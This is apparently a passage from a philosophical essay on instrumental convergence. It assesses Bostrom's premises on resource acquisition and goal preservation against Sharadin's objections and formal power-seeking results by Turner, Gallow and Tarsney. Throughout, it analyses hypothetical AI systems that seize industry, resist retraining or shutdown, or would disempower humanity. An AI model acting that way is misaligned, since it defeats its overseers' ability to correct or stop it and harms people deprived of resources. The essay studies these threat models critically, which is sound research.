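2. Acquiring extreme amounts of physical resources promotes a superintelligent agent's goals, almost whatever they are.
3. So a superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to acquire extreme amounts of physical resources, almost whatever its goals are.

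The first premise follows from promotionalism, and the conclusion follows from the two premises. Sharadin also grants that the reason in the conclusion would be dangerous, since an agent that took so much could leave people without what they need. Only the second premise is left to assess, and that requires a criterion of promotion.

The premise that acquiring resources promotes almost any goal is intuitively appealing. Energy is useful for most purposes, and an agent with more than it needs can sell the surplus and buy something else, so there seems to be no point at which more would stop helping. Sharadin doesn't think this intuitive appeal is enough, because anyone who accepts the conclusion might reasonably decide that nobody should build these systems. Bostrom usually writes as if promoting a goal means making it more likely to be achieved, as when he says that attaining certain things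 "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized".

Bostrom claims only that the premise holds for a wide range of goals and situations, so a single counterexample wouldn't refute it. A critic has to show that it fails for a wide range of them too.

### Extreme resources rather than what?

On the contrastive criterion, the second premise is incomplete until somebody names an alternative to acquiring extreme resources. Sharadin tries two.

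Sharadin accepts that the premise is very plausible if the alternative is acquiring no resources at all. But then the conclusion is only that the agent has a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than none. Like Brett's reason to cook and eat people rather than poison, this reason should worry us only if the agent is likely to face that choice. Sharadin thinks superintelligent agents rarely would, and he suggests we could even make sure of this by guaranteeing every agent a basic income.

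If the alternative is acquiring moderate resources, the conclusion would be dangerous, assuming that people are safe only while the agent's share stays moderate. But Sharadin thinks the premise is then false. If he wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now, he is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. Some goals, such as belonging to the middle class, rule out extreme resources. He concludes that the argument fails either way, because under the other alternative the premise is true but the conclusion is harmless.

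The basic income supports this argument less than it seems to. Suppose an agent's chance of success is .1 with no resources, .6 with moderate resources and .9 with extreme resources. If we guarantee it moderate resources, we remove the option of having none, but it has the same reason as before to seek extreme resources, which would raise its chance from .6 to .9. This choice can arise in ordinary situations, because an agent can compare extreme with moderate resources whenever it can acquire either. A basic income would protect us only from agents whose goals need no more than moderate resources. The gum example would have to show that most agents are like that.

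Bostrom also comes close to naming the dangerous alternative. He says that a system built to calculate the decimals of pi would turn on people in a situation where it "expects a greater number of decimals of pi to be calculated" by destroying humanity than by continuing to cooperate. A contrastivist can accept that claim as it stands. But the claim is conditional on the agent's expectations, and we can't infer from it how often an agent with some other goal would be in such a situation.

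### Small gains for easy goals

Sharadin seems slightly more likely to buy his gum with a million dollars than with one, since the price might have gone up or he might drop his dollar coin on the way. The contrastive criterion has no threshold, so any increase in his chance of success, however small, counts as promotion.

However, the premise is about acquiring resources, while his example compares having a dollar with having a million. Someone who sets out to make a million dollars first will not be buying gum right now, so pursuing extreme resources instead of making do with a dollar defeats this goal.

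Goals with a later deadline are less clear. Take an AI system whose only goal is to have made ten paperclips by the end of the year, and suppose it has a .999 chance of doing so with one machine and some wire. If it first took control of a large part of the world's industry, it could replace anything that broke, and its chance would then be .9995. But people might stop it on the way, in which case it would make no paperclips. If there is a .01 chance that they would, its overall chance is

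.99 × .9995 ≈ .9895,

and acquiring extreme resources sets its goal back. If there is only a .0001 chance, the figure is

.9999 × .9995 ≈ .9994,

which is slightly better than .999. The attempt helps only if the chance that people would stop it is below about 1 in 2,000. A weak system would be unlikely to meet that condition, but Bostrom's argument is about systems that might.

So even very easy goals could sometimes support the contrast between extreme and moderate resources, but only very slightly. If an agent's chance of success with moderate resources is p, more resources can add at most 1 − p, which is .001 here. The agent could also make the paperclips in January and look for more wire only if something went wrong, which might give it a .9999 chance without any conquest. Acquiring extreme resources rather than using one machine would still promote its goal, but the agent would have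 more reason to start early.

Sharadin sets aside how strong these reasons would be, but he suspects they are very weak and has argued for this elsewhere. Even a very weak reason can decide what an agent does if the agent has no other reasons. A gain of .0004 would be enough for the paperclip system to attempt conquest if it had no better plan and wanted nothing else, but the same gain would probably matter little if it also wanted its developers to keep trusting it.

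*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) raises a similar difficulty about self-preservation, which Bostrom also thinks almost any agent has reason to pursue. An agent can have several final goals, and something that serves one of them may not serve the set as a whole. So we can't infer that an agent is likely to preserve itself just because doing so would serve one of its goals. We also need assumptions about its other goals and how much weight each goal has. The same is true of acquiring resources. Under promotionalism, an agent has a reason to do whatever promotes one of its goals, but we can't predict what it will do from that reason alone.

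### Do more resources improve the fit?

Sharadin thinks the fit criterion gives Bostrom no more help. He sees no reason why possible worlds where the agent has more resources should fit an arbitrary goal better. Sia's goal, for instance, is only about sand and counting. If Sharadin already has a million dollars and gains another, the world fits his goal of buying gum no better than before.

More resources would improve the fit if the goal itself included having them, as a miser's does. But Bostrom can't assume that most goals are like that, because his argument is meant to show that an agent could be dangerous even if its goal sounded harmless.

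This reply depends on treating a world as the state of things at a single moment. If we compare whole histories instead, acquiring a thousand counting machines promotes Sia's goal as long as it leads to more counting, even though the goal isn't about machines.

Ranking worlds by resources alone is also misleading, because many of the worlds near the top are ones where the agent leaves its resources idle or spends them on something else. The fit criterion concerns the world that would result if this agent, with this goal, acquired the resources, and in that world it would presumably use them to pursue the goal. Sharadin accepts that resources could make a complete count of the sand more likely, but he answers that anyone who appeals to this has gone back to probabilities, and so to the contrastive criterion and its problems. If worlds are whole histories, though, the fit criterion gives the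 result Bostrom wants in Sia's case without using probabilities.

Acquiring more resources doesn't promote every goal. The history where Sharadin has a million dollars and buys gum fits his goal no better than the one where he has a dollar and buys gum. If Sia could finish the beach with a single machine, a thousand machines would only let her finish sooner, which isn't part of what she wants. When we compare histories, we also have to specify the alternative, so we must again ask whether it is having no resources or having moderate resources.

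It is too generous to count any resemblance to success as fit, though doing so might make Bostrom's premise true even for momentary worlds. On that view, a beach with a thousand counting machines on it fits the goal better because it looks more like a beach that somebody has finished counting. *Probabilistic promotion and ability* gives the example of a man in Montreal who wants to drive across Canada and watch the sun set over the Pacific. The world has run out of fuel, and he has only enough to reach Saskatchewan. A world where he drives halfway resembles one where he drives all the way, yet the drive seems pointless. Elson offers this as an objection to fit in general, but it is also a reason not to rescue Bostrom's premise with such a loose notion of fit.

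### Goals with no finishing point

The goals of having gum and living a middle-class life are easy to satisfy, but most of Bostrom's examples are goals that an agent could pursue indefinitely, such as calculating the decimals of pi. Sharadin calls these goals open-ended. He admits that more resources can seem certain to help with them, but he has two replies.

Sharadin's first objection is that Bostrom's conclusion concerns superintelligent agents in general. Even if extreme resources promote every open-ended goal, Bostrom would still have to show that most such agents have open-ended goals. Sharadin sees no reason to believe they do, and he cites formal work by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow as evidence against a claim of that kind.

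This is a fair reply to an argument that assumes nothing about what agents want. It is less reassuring about any particular agent, and Sharadin acknowledges that a superintelligent agent with an open-ended goal of this sort would be frightening. If developers tend to build systems that pursue open-ended goals, it hardly matters how rare those goals are among all possible goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a related objection to a formal argument by Turner and colleagues, who drew conclusions from what happens under most rearrangements of an agent's values. It argues that we can infer little from such facts about how the agent will behave. For the same reason, we couldn't infer that an agent was safe from the fact that most rearrangements of its values would make it harmless.

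Sharadin's second reply distinguishes having resources from pursuing them. He would happily have many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them. Pursuing extreme amounts of resources is usually harder than pursuing moderate amounts, and it can go wrong in far more damaging ways. So trying to get more resources may not be better for an open-ended goal, even if having more always is.

He is right that the one doesn't follow from the other. But the distinction matters less as the agent becomes more capable, because it is less likely to fail. It also matters less if the agent can add to its resources gradually and stop when the risk becomes too high. And a system whose only goal was to compute digits of pi would have nothing else to do with its time, unlike most people who don't want to pursue millions.

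Both sides face a further problem. Pi has infinitely many decimals, so if the goal is to calculate them all, the probability of success is 0 whatever the agent does, and on any probabilistic criterion nothing promotes the goal. Sharadin asks whether pursuing extreme resources makes the satisfaction of such a goal "more likely", but a goal with no finishing point can't be satisfied. We could replace it with a series of achievable goals, such as calculating at least a trillion digits and calculating at least two trillion, or we could use expected fit.

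In a note, Sharadin says that his objections to the contrastive probabilistic criterion apply equally to the expected-fit version. They do for the gum, where success is all or nothing. But with pi, the result depends on how we measure fit. Suppose an agent is certain to calculate 1 trillion digits with moderate resources. If it pursues extreme resources, it has a .9 chance of calculating 1,000 trillion, but otherwise it loses everything and calculates none. Let n be the number of digits in trillions. Here are three ways of scoring the outcomes:

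| Score for n trillion digits | Moderate resources | Pursuing extreme resources |
|---|---|---|
| n/(n + .01) | .99 | .90 |
| n/(n + 1) | .50 | .90 |
| n, with no upper limit | 1 | 900 |

On the first measure, the first trillion digits already give the agent nearly all it could want, and pursuing extreme resources sets its goal back. On the second, pursuing them promotes the goal. The third is the natural measure for an agent that wants as many digits as possible and values each one equally, though it isn't strictly a measure of fit, because fit can't exceed 1. That agent would do better to pursue extreme resources even with only a .01 chance of getting them, because its expected total would still be 10 trillion digits.

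Bostrom's premise is thus most secure for agents whose goals never level off. An open-ended goal isn't enough. The agent in the first row of the table benefits from every extra digit, but too little to justify the risk.

### One worse option is enough

Sharadin mentions the minimal criterion only in a note. He agrees with a referee that the criterion seems to undermine Bostrom's case too, because pursuing extreme resources won't usually outrank everything else an agent could do.

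Elson's criterion in *Probabilistic promotion and ability* requires only that an action beat at least one alternative, whereas Snedegar's definition of a reason requires it to beat all of them.

Acquiring resources very easily satisfies Elson's criterion. Sia could bury her counting machines or walk into the sea, and either would be worse for her count than acquiring a thousand more machines. Most agents can do something equally self-defeating. But if going off to make a million dollars makes it certain that Sharadin won't buy gum right now, it is as bad for his goal as throwing his dollar in the river, and no option is worse, so it doesn't promote that goal. Acquiring resources also doesn't promote a goal whose chance of success is the same whatever the agent does. For a wide range of other goals, though, the criterion seems to support the second premise.

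Bostrom's conclusion then follows, but it isn't very alarming, because on the same criterion Sia also has a reason to acquire one machine and a reason to count by hand. If another option would serve her count better than acquiring a thousand machines, then acquiring them also dispromotes her goal, and on Elson's account she has a reason against it too. To find what she has most reason to do, we have to rank her options, which again means comparing extreme resources with moderate ones.

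Sharadin could therefore give up the note and keep his verdict on Bostrom. In setting out the argument, he assumed that it would be dangerous if almost every agent had an instrumental reason to acquire extreme resources. On Elson's criterion, agents have instrumental reasons to do nearly everything, so we learn very little from the fact that they have this one.

### Keeping a goal in order to achieve it

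Bostrom's convergent reasons also include a reason to preserve one's present goals. *Institutional AI* (2026) restates the rationale, which is that an agent is more likely to act on its present goals in the future if it still has them then. A system whose goal is to calculate pi should therefore resist any attempt to change that goal.

Keeping a goal seems to promote it on the probabilistic criteria whenever success depends on the agent's later efforts. But if a machine is already calculating the digits and will carry on by itself, keeping the goal may make no difference. And if people would switch off any system they found to have this goal, the agent might do more for the goal by losing it.

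In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that a rational agent needn't preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Bostrom's thesis concerns only means-rationality. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

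In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight. She paints all day and doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer wants a blue wall, and she does no painting. There seems to be no day on which she has the goal and neglects the means to it.

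One might object that on the first day Marian neglects a necessary means to her goal. She still wants the wall blue then, and she knows she won't finish it unless she keeps wanting to, which she could ensure by pressing a button. Southan, Ward and Semler reply that keeping a goal is not like other means. If Marian threw away her brushes, she would fail the next day at something she still wanted to do, whereas if she gives up the goal, she will no longer have it when she fails to finish the wall.

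That reply fails because someone can be means-irrational and still achieve her end. Suppose a woman intends to go to her sister's wedding, believes she must book a train seat today to get there, and doesn't bother. She is irrational today even if a neighbour unexpectedly drives her there tomorrow. Her mistake is to neglect what she believes to be a necessary means, and she makes it before anyone can know whether she will reach the wedding. By the same standard, Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button.

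Even if the reply works, it doesn't affect the claim about promotion. Southan, Ward and Semler deny that an agent is irrational if it lets a goal go, but they don't deny that keeping the goal usually makes the agent more likely to achieve it. On the contrastive criterion, Marian's pressing the button rather than leaving it alone still promotes her goal of having a blue wall, so according to promotionalism she has an instrumental reason to press it.

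Someone can have a reason to do something without being irrational for not doing it, and the reverse is also possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* describes a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that he can do so by pressing a button. If he intends to press it, his attitudes may be coherent in a way. But on theories that base reasons on what is valuable, it presumably isn't true that he ought to intend this. If Southan and his colleagues are right, Marian is the opposite case, since she has a reason to keep her goal but could give it up without being incoherent.

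Bostrom's prediction holds if an agent has a reason to keep its goal, has no reason to drop it, and acts on its reasons. Such an agent will keep its goal even if rationality doesn't strictly require it to. To block the prediction, one would have to show that Marian has no reason to press the button, and that depends on when an agent must have a goal for that goal to count.

### When must the agent have the goal?

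In Sharadin and Dellsén's fig biscuit case, the agent doesn't have the goal yet. If the man who will get a biscuit anyway promoted a desire by locking himself in, he would have a reason to lock the door today for the sake of a desire he doesn't have yet, which they find even harder to accept. They suggest that the desire must exist before the action. For people who think we can satisfy desires that have ceased to exist, they offer a looser version that requires only that the desire has existed by then.

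Marian's case is the reverse of his, because she has the goal now and might not have it later. The table compares the two cases under three ways of counting, assuming that someone is certain to warn the man about his allergy if he leaves the door open.

| What we count | Marian presses | She doesn't | He locks the door | He doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals the agent has when acting that come true | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
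| Goals that fail while the agent has them | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goals that come true while the agent has them | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Southan and his colleagues defend Marian by counting the goals that fail while she has them. By that measure, she does equally well whether or not she presses the button. But this makes failure too easy to avoid. Suppose a student wants to finish her thesis by June and can either write it or take a pill that removes the ambition. If we count only failures, taking the pill serves her as well as writing the thesis does. People do give up ambitions without being irrational, but a student who still wants to finish seems to have more reason to write than to take the pill.

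Counting goals that come true while the agent has them gives Marian a reason to press the button, but it also gives the man a reason to lock the door. An agent that tried to raise this count would adopt goals that were about to come true anyway, such as the goal that the sun rise tomorrow.

Counting the goals an agent has when it acts gives the more plausible answer in both cases. Marian and the man with the biscuit both affect which goals they will have. But Marian does so as a means to something she already wants, while the man doesn't yet want anything that locking the door would bring about. This rule also covers goals that are fulfilled after the agent's death, so the man who wants his ashes scattered at sea can promote that goal by writing it in his will.

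The rule can exclude actions that prepare for future desires. Suppose a woman isn't thirsty now but knows that she will be when she crosses a desert tomorrow. Filling a bottle today seems to promote a goal, but she doesn't have the desire for water before she acts. Unless she already wants her future self to be comfortable, the rule implies that filling the bottle promotes none of her goals.

One could relax the rule to include future goals that the agent will have whatever she does now. The woman will be thirsty tomorrow with or without the bottle, so her thirst would count. The man's wish for a biscuit wouldn't, because whether he has that wish depends on whether he locks the door. Marian would still have a reason to press her button, because her present goal would count as before, but she might also have a reason not to. If she were certain to want a white wall next week, painting it blue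 would promote her present goal and set back a future one, and the rule doesn't include a way to weigh them against each other.

The same choice arises in designing an artificial agent. Suppose a system values paperclips and has two rounds to act. It can keep its goal and make 10 paperclips in each round, or it can make 12 paperclips in the first round, come to value cakes instead, and make 15 cakes in the second. If it judges both rounds by its initial values, keeping the goal gives it 20 and switching gives it 12, so it keeps the goal. If it judges each round by the values it will have in that round, and a cake then counts for as much as a paperclip does now, keeping the goal still gives it 20 but switching gives it 27, so it switches to the goal that is easier to achieve.

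A commenter on *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan's online post about the paper, argues that AI systems will plausibly have preferences of the first kind. The commenter says that people are roughly like that, current systems seem to be a bit like that, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that aren't. This may well be a better argument for expecting AI systems to preserve their goals than means-rationality alone. But it depends on what developers are likely to build, whereas Bostrom wanted a conclusion about almost any superintelligent agent.

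An AI system could easily face a choice between keeping its goal and losing it, because developers may want to retrain it. It is less likely to face a choice between extreme resources and none. But this doesn't settle how far it should go to preserve its goal. A system that wants to buy a stick of gum needs to keep that goal only until it reaches the shop. If it first made sure that nobody could ever change its mind, it would delay the purchase and set its goal back.

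## How many goals an action serves

There are infinitely many possible goals, so nobody can check them one at a time to count how many an action promotes. Researchers who want to make "almost whatever the goal" precise usually look at choices instead. They draw a utility at random for each possible outcome, then work out how often an agent with such utilities would choose a given action.

### Three places to go

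Suppose a woman has to choose between two trains. The coast train stops at two towns, and she can get off at either. The mountain train runs non-stop to a single village. We know nothing about her tastes, so we draw a utility for each of the three places independently from the same continuous distribution, which makes the probability of a tie 0. She takes the coast train unless the village is her favourite. Each place is equally likely to be her favourite, so she takes the coast train with probability 2/3. If the coast train stops at n towns, the probability is n/(n + 1), which is .9 for nine towns and .99 for ninety-nine.

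The probability that she takes the coast train is 2/3 whenever every rearrangement of the utilities is equally likely. If the three utilities are 9, 5 and 1, for example, there are six ways to assign them to the three places. The village gets the 9 in two of them, so she takes the coast train in the other four. The same is true of any three different numbers. This argument assumes symmetry but doesn't require independence, so her utilities could be correlated, for example because some people enjoy every place they visit and others enjoy none.

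The result also requires that she cares only about where she ends up, not about the fare or the view, and that she will choose the better town when she gets there. And it depends on how we count outcomes. If the village has three guest houses and we treat a stay in each as a separate outcome, the coast train offers two of the five outcomes, and she takes it with probability 2/5.

### Rearranging the rewards

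*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) proves general theorems of this kind. In its model, an agent moves among a finite number of states and at each step receives a reward that depends on its state. Later rewards may count for less than earlier ones. The agent follows an optimal policy, one that does at least as well as any other.

This comparison doesn't require a distribution over rewards. It starts with any assignment of rewards to states and covers every way of rearranging those rewards. One action "tends to" be optimal over another if, for every starting assignment, at least as many rearrangements favour the first as favour the second. "Most" can therefore mean as little as half, though there are also proven conditions under which the reverse claim fails.

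Their theorem about keeping options open holds however much the agent discounts the future. It compares two actions that lead to separate parts of the environment, each of which the agent can reach only through that action. If swapping states in pairs turns the options after one action into a copy contained in the options after the other, the action with more options tends to be optimal. The coast train meets this condition because swapping the village with either town turns the mountain train's only option into one of the coast train's. Whenever the mountain train is better, the same swap gives an assignment on which the coast train is better, so the mountain train can't be better on a majority of assignments.

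Another theorem concerns agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time, so temporary rewards don't matter. Such agents tend to end up in the parts of the environment with more places to settle. Being switched off is usually modelled as a state the agent can never leave. It is only one of many places to settle, so these agents tend to avoid it. The same reasoning applies to Pac-Man when a ghost is about to catch the player from the left. Going left leads only to the end of the game, whereas staying alive keeps thousands of other final states within reach. Most rearrangements of the rewards therefore favour staying alive, although few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

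*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) improved on the lower bound of one half. In one small environment, avoiding the dead end is optimal under at least three-quarters of the rearrangements, which matches n/(n + 1) when three other outcomes are open. The paper suggests that dying immediately would be optimal for Pac-Man under perhaps only one reward function in a million.

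Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state as, roughly, the average reward an agent could get from then on, taken over the whole range of reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random rewards. A state with more power is not always the one most agents prefer, because a large gain for a few agents can raise the average. The paper includes an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

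The theorems apply only to optimal policies in finite environments where the agent always knows its state. The paper also conjectures that optimal agents who care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* points out that the theorems imply little about this conjecture. Power here means being well placed to get whatever one wants, so an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek it too.

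### Which means random desires favour

Bostrom lists five things that he thinks almost any agent has reason to pursue: its own survival, the preservation of its goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests the list by giving an agent random desires. He assumes that every possible world is equally desirable on average, that its desirability is as likely to be above the average by any given amount as below it, and that the desirability of one world is independent of that of another. He counts an action as favoured if the agent chooses it from n actions with a probability above 1/n. An action could therefore be favoured over a hundred others and still be very unlikely.

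In a single choice between two actions, with no further choices to come, random desires are as likely to support one action as the other, however we describe the actions and their consequences. With three or more actions, there is a small bias. If desirability is normally distributed, the agent is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance.

Suppose one action leads to a single outcome for sure, and each of two others leads to a coin toss between two further outcomes of its own. In any pair of these actions, each is equally likely to be the better one. But the sure outcome has a probability of about .37 of being the best of the three, compared with about .32 for each coin toss. The average of two random utilities tends to be closer to the middle than a single one, so a coin toss is less likely to be the best option and also less likely to be the worst. Gallow sees no reason to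 think that acquiring resources or technology generally leaves less to chance. Improving one's own cognition might leave more to chance, since it is hard to predict what a cleverer version of oneself will do.

He finds two more biases when the agent has a series of choices. One is towards actions that allow more choices later. In his example, an agent can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for tomorrow's. She waits on the first day unless the first prize is the one she wants most, so the example has the same structure as the train example, with more stops.

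The other bias is towards keeping her desires. Suppose she will later choose between *a* and *b*. She can keep her present desires, or adopt new ones that will certainly lead her to choose *a*. If she keeps her desires, she can have whichever she likes better of two worlds, one with *a* and one with *b*. If she changes them, she gets a third world, with the new desires and *a*. Gallow concludes that she will keep her desires more than half the time. If the utilities of the three worlds also have the same distribution, the probability is 2/3, for the same reason as with the trains.

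Gallow therefore finds that random desires favour only one item on Bostrom's list, preserving goals, and he claims this only for many decisions, not all. The bias towards later choices does not always favour survival. In Gallow's example, an agent can take a safe option, which keeps her alive but ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. An agent with random desires is much more likely to play, because playing allows more choices.

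In a shorter version, the safe option leads to one outcome, and an agent who survives a single round chooses between two others. If all the utilities, including that of dying, are independent and follow the same normal distribution, the agent plays with a probability of about .65, compared with 2/3 if there were no risk of death. The danger makes so little difference because death is, on average, no worse than any other outcome for an agent with random desires.

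A reader of Gallow's online draft *Instrumental Convergence?* objected to the way he moves from single choices to series of choices. In the reader's example, an agent has a million steps in which to make small changes to the world, and can use the first step to improve its technology so that all its later changes are larger. Nearly every best plan could begin with that step, even though any two particular complete plans are equally likely to be preferred. Gallow replied that there may be more plans that begin with technology, but that such plans may also be less predictable, and he didn't know which of these competing biases would be stronger.

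The reader then suggested a version in which everything is predictable and technology makes the changes larger but not more numerous, so that neither bias applies. Whether technology still helps depends on how an agent values similar worlds. Suppose one train stops at two neighbouring towns and another stops at two very different ones. If the four towns' utilities are independent and identically distributed, a random traveller is equally likely to take either train. But if each traveller likes the two neighbouring towns equally, the first train offers only one utility and the second offers two, so she takes the second with probability 2/3. Being able to make larger changes to the world is a similar advantage, which Gallow leaves out by treating the utilities of all worlds as independent.

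### Ranking options by power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, doesn't assume independence. He thinks that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, we are entitled to only three assumptions about its utilities:

- Every rearrangement of the utilities among the outcomes is equally likely.
- We can't rule out any range of utilities in advance.
- The agent is almost certain not to be indifferent between all outcomes.

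His random agent maximises expected utility in a finite series of choices and chance events, with at least three possible final outcomes, and picks at random when two options are tied. Tarsney then considers ways of ranking the situations the agent could put itself in. A ranking is weakly convergent if a random agent choosing between two situations is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose that one, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Each condition must hold for every distribution of utilities that meets the three assumptions.

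He identifies power with the range of lotteries available to the agent, where a lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome. One situation could offer a wider range than another in several ways.

| What the more powerful situation offers | Strongest kind of convergence |
|---|---|
| All the other's lotteries, and more | strict |
| All the other's lotteries, with room to spare in every direction | absolute |
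| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, and more | weak |
| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, with room to spare in every direction | strict |

"Room to spare" means that for each lottery in question, the agent could also have any lottery close to it. She can then always do slightly better by moving a little probability from an outcome she likes less to one she likes more. Without the relabelling, this applies to every lottery the weaker situation offers, so practically every agent prefers the stronger situation.

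Relabelling means exchanging outcomes, as when we swapped the village with a town. A relabelled copy with something added guarantees only weak convergence, as the following case shows. Going up gives the agent a lottery with chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for outcomes *x*, *y* and *z*. Going down lets her choose between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and one with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Exchanging *x* and *y* turns the lottery from going up into the first of these, so going down gives her more power in this sense. But she goes up if she prefers *x* to *y* and down if she prefers *y* to *x*, and the two preferences are equally likely.

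Tarsney uses these results to give some support to items on Bostrom's list. An agent that no longer exists has only one lottery available, the one that results from its doing nothing. If it could get the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing, survival makes available every lottery that death does, and usually more. Free information never removes a lottery either, since the agent could ignore it.

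Tarsney's result is more favourable to survival than Gallow's, partly because the two treat outcomes differently. Gallow describes worlds in enough detail that two different actions never lead to the same one. So a world where the agent dies differs from a world where she lives and does nothing, and her desires may favour either. Tarsney's inclusion relation requires that different choices can lead to the same outcome. He admits that real options rarely stand in this relation, because nearly every choice rules out something that another would leave open.

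Many pairs of options can't be ranked without knowing more about the goals. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One action lets the agent rule out an outcome of her choice, and the other nine are then equally likely. The other action lets her raise the probability of one outcome to 3/12, and each of the rest then has probability 1/12. The table compares an agent who is easy to please, with utility 1 for nine outcomes and 0 for the tenth, with one who is hard to please, with utility 1 for a single outcome and 0 for the rest.

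| Agent | Ruling one outcome out | Making one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | .92 |
| Hard to please | .11 | .25 |

A distribution can meet all three assumptions and still make almost every agent easy to please, or almost every agent hard to please. The assumptions therefore don't determine which action a random agent is more likely to choose. Tarsney concludes that no ranking by power that covers every pair of options can be even weakly convergent. We can rank two options without knowing the agent's goals when the options are suitably related, such as when one contains a copy of the other with room to spare. In other cases, we may need to know a lot about where the agent's utilities come from to predict its choice.

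Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is an exception. No situation is better for an expected-utility maximiser, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects his results to be more informative about agents with a good chance of getting such power than about agents that many others can resist.

A person can have even absolute power without taking anything from anyone else. In one example, several friends are ordering a pizza, and each would go along with whatever toppings another suggested. Each could get any pizza on the menu, so they all have absolute power over the order. They would compete for power if they wanted different toppings and wouldn't give way.

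### Best for most agents, useful for most goals

All these results concern the action that an agent with random utilities would choose, which is the best one for her. An action can promote a goal without being the best way to pursue it, as Bertie's sporadic training does. So the number of goals for which an action is best may differ greatly from the number it promotes.

Suppose an agent has m actions, each certain to lead to a different outcome, and the outcomes' utilities are independent and identically distributed. If each set of utilities measures how well the outcomes fit a goal, we can ask what share of random goals a given action serves.

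| What we count | Share of goals | With 3 actions | With 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals for which the action is best | 1/m | .33 | .01 |
| Goals it promotes rather than one named alternative | 1/2 | .5 | .5 |
| Goals it promotes on Elson's minimal criterion | (m − 1)/m | .67 | .99 |

On Elson's criterion, any one of a hundred arbitrary actions promotes 99% of goals, because it only has to avoid coming last.

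An action can promote every goal in a group without being the best way to achieve any of them. Suppose ten people each want to learn a different craft, and there is a free workshop for each craft. Anyone who goes to the right workshop is certain to learn her craft. Anyone who spends the time earning money instead has a .9 chance of learning whichever craft she likes, and anyone who does nothing has no chance. Compared with doing nothing, earning money promotes all ten goals, but it isn't the best option for anybody. A random member of this group would never choose it, although she would if the workshops closed.

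If an action is strictly the best for some goal, doing it rather than any available alternative promotes that goal. So a theorem that an action is strictly the best for two-thirds of goals implies that it promotes at least two-thirds of them. But a proof that random agents seldom choose an action doesn't imply that it seldom promotes their goals, because an action can promote a goal without being the best one for it.

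When there are only two actions, an action is best for a goal exactly when taking it rather than the other promotes that goal, at least for an agent with a single goal measured by expected fit. Gallow's result about pairs therefore applies to promotion. If no further choices follow, acquiring resources rather than not acquiring them promotes only half of all random goals. This is less damaging to Bostrom than it sounds, because the point of having resources is to use them later.

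Bostrom argues that certain things are useful for a wide range of goals, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* calls the first claim Goal Realization and the second Goal Pursuit. It adds a much stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that many agents would pursue these things to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Goal Realization is true if these things promote a wide range of goals, but whether agents would pursue them also depends on the agents' other goals and options.

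### Whose goals are typical?

Another reader of Gallow's draft thought that talk of "most goals" was arbitrary at best and perhaps incoherent. On this view, the only distribution over goals that isn't arbitrary is the one produced by the training we actually use to build AI systems, and it's far from obvious that this distribution favours dangerous behaviour. Similarly, Turner and colleagues note in a footnote that counting every rearrangement of the rewards equally is a choice, and that designers may be more likely to specify some rearrangements than others.

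When another reader doubted that his models applied to reality, Gallow replied that he had used the most natural distribution he could find, to be fair to Bostrom, and that anyone who rejects it should say which distribution would make agents likely to seek power. This is a reasonable demand of Bostrom's defenders. But the orthogonality thesis, which motivates Gallow's choice, concerns only which goals are possible and doesn't imply that they are all equally likely. Gallow agrees it is a fair concern that training a system for a task may make it more likely to want to do that task, but he sets the matter aside.

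Tarsney's appeal to ignorance assumes less, but it still assumes symmetry, and the guest house example showed that symmetry depends on how we divide up the outcomes. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* uses this point against Turner and colleagues. Suppose we replace the single state of being switched off with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem about keeping options open implies that most reward functions favour going there. If we accept this, we have an easy way to make agents harmless. If we reply that a sensible agent would recognise how similar the states in Dreamland are and value them alike, we give up the method of counting used to show that agents avoid shutdown.

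The second answer seems right, and it limits what we can learn from any symmetric distribution. Several of Gallow's readers objected to independence, arguing that agents will probably value similar worlds similarly. Tarsney drops independence but keeps symmetry, which doesn't meet this objection because symmetry treats every pair of outcomes alike. Suppose the utilities of the two coastal towns have a correlation of .9, while the village's utility is independent of both. If all three follow the same normal distribution, the traveller takes the coast train with a probability of about .55 instead of .67. Similarity weakens Bostrom's case for options that are merely numerous, but it strengthens his case for technology that lets an agent bring about very different worlds.

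A defender of the theorems could say that they don't depend on finding the right distribution, since they hold for the rearrangements of any reward function. Their conclusion would fail for actual systems only if those systems' goals were among the exceptions. But developers choose rewards for a purpose, so that could easily happen. An agent that assigns 3 to being switched off and at most 2 to everything else will let us switch it off, even if most rearrangements of its values would make it resist.

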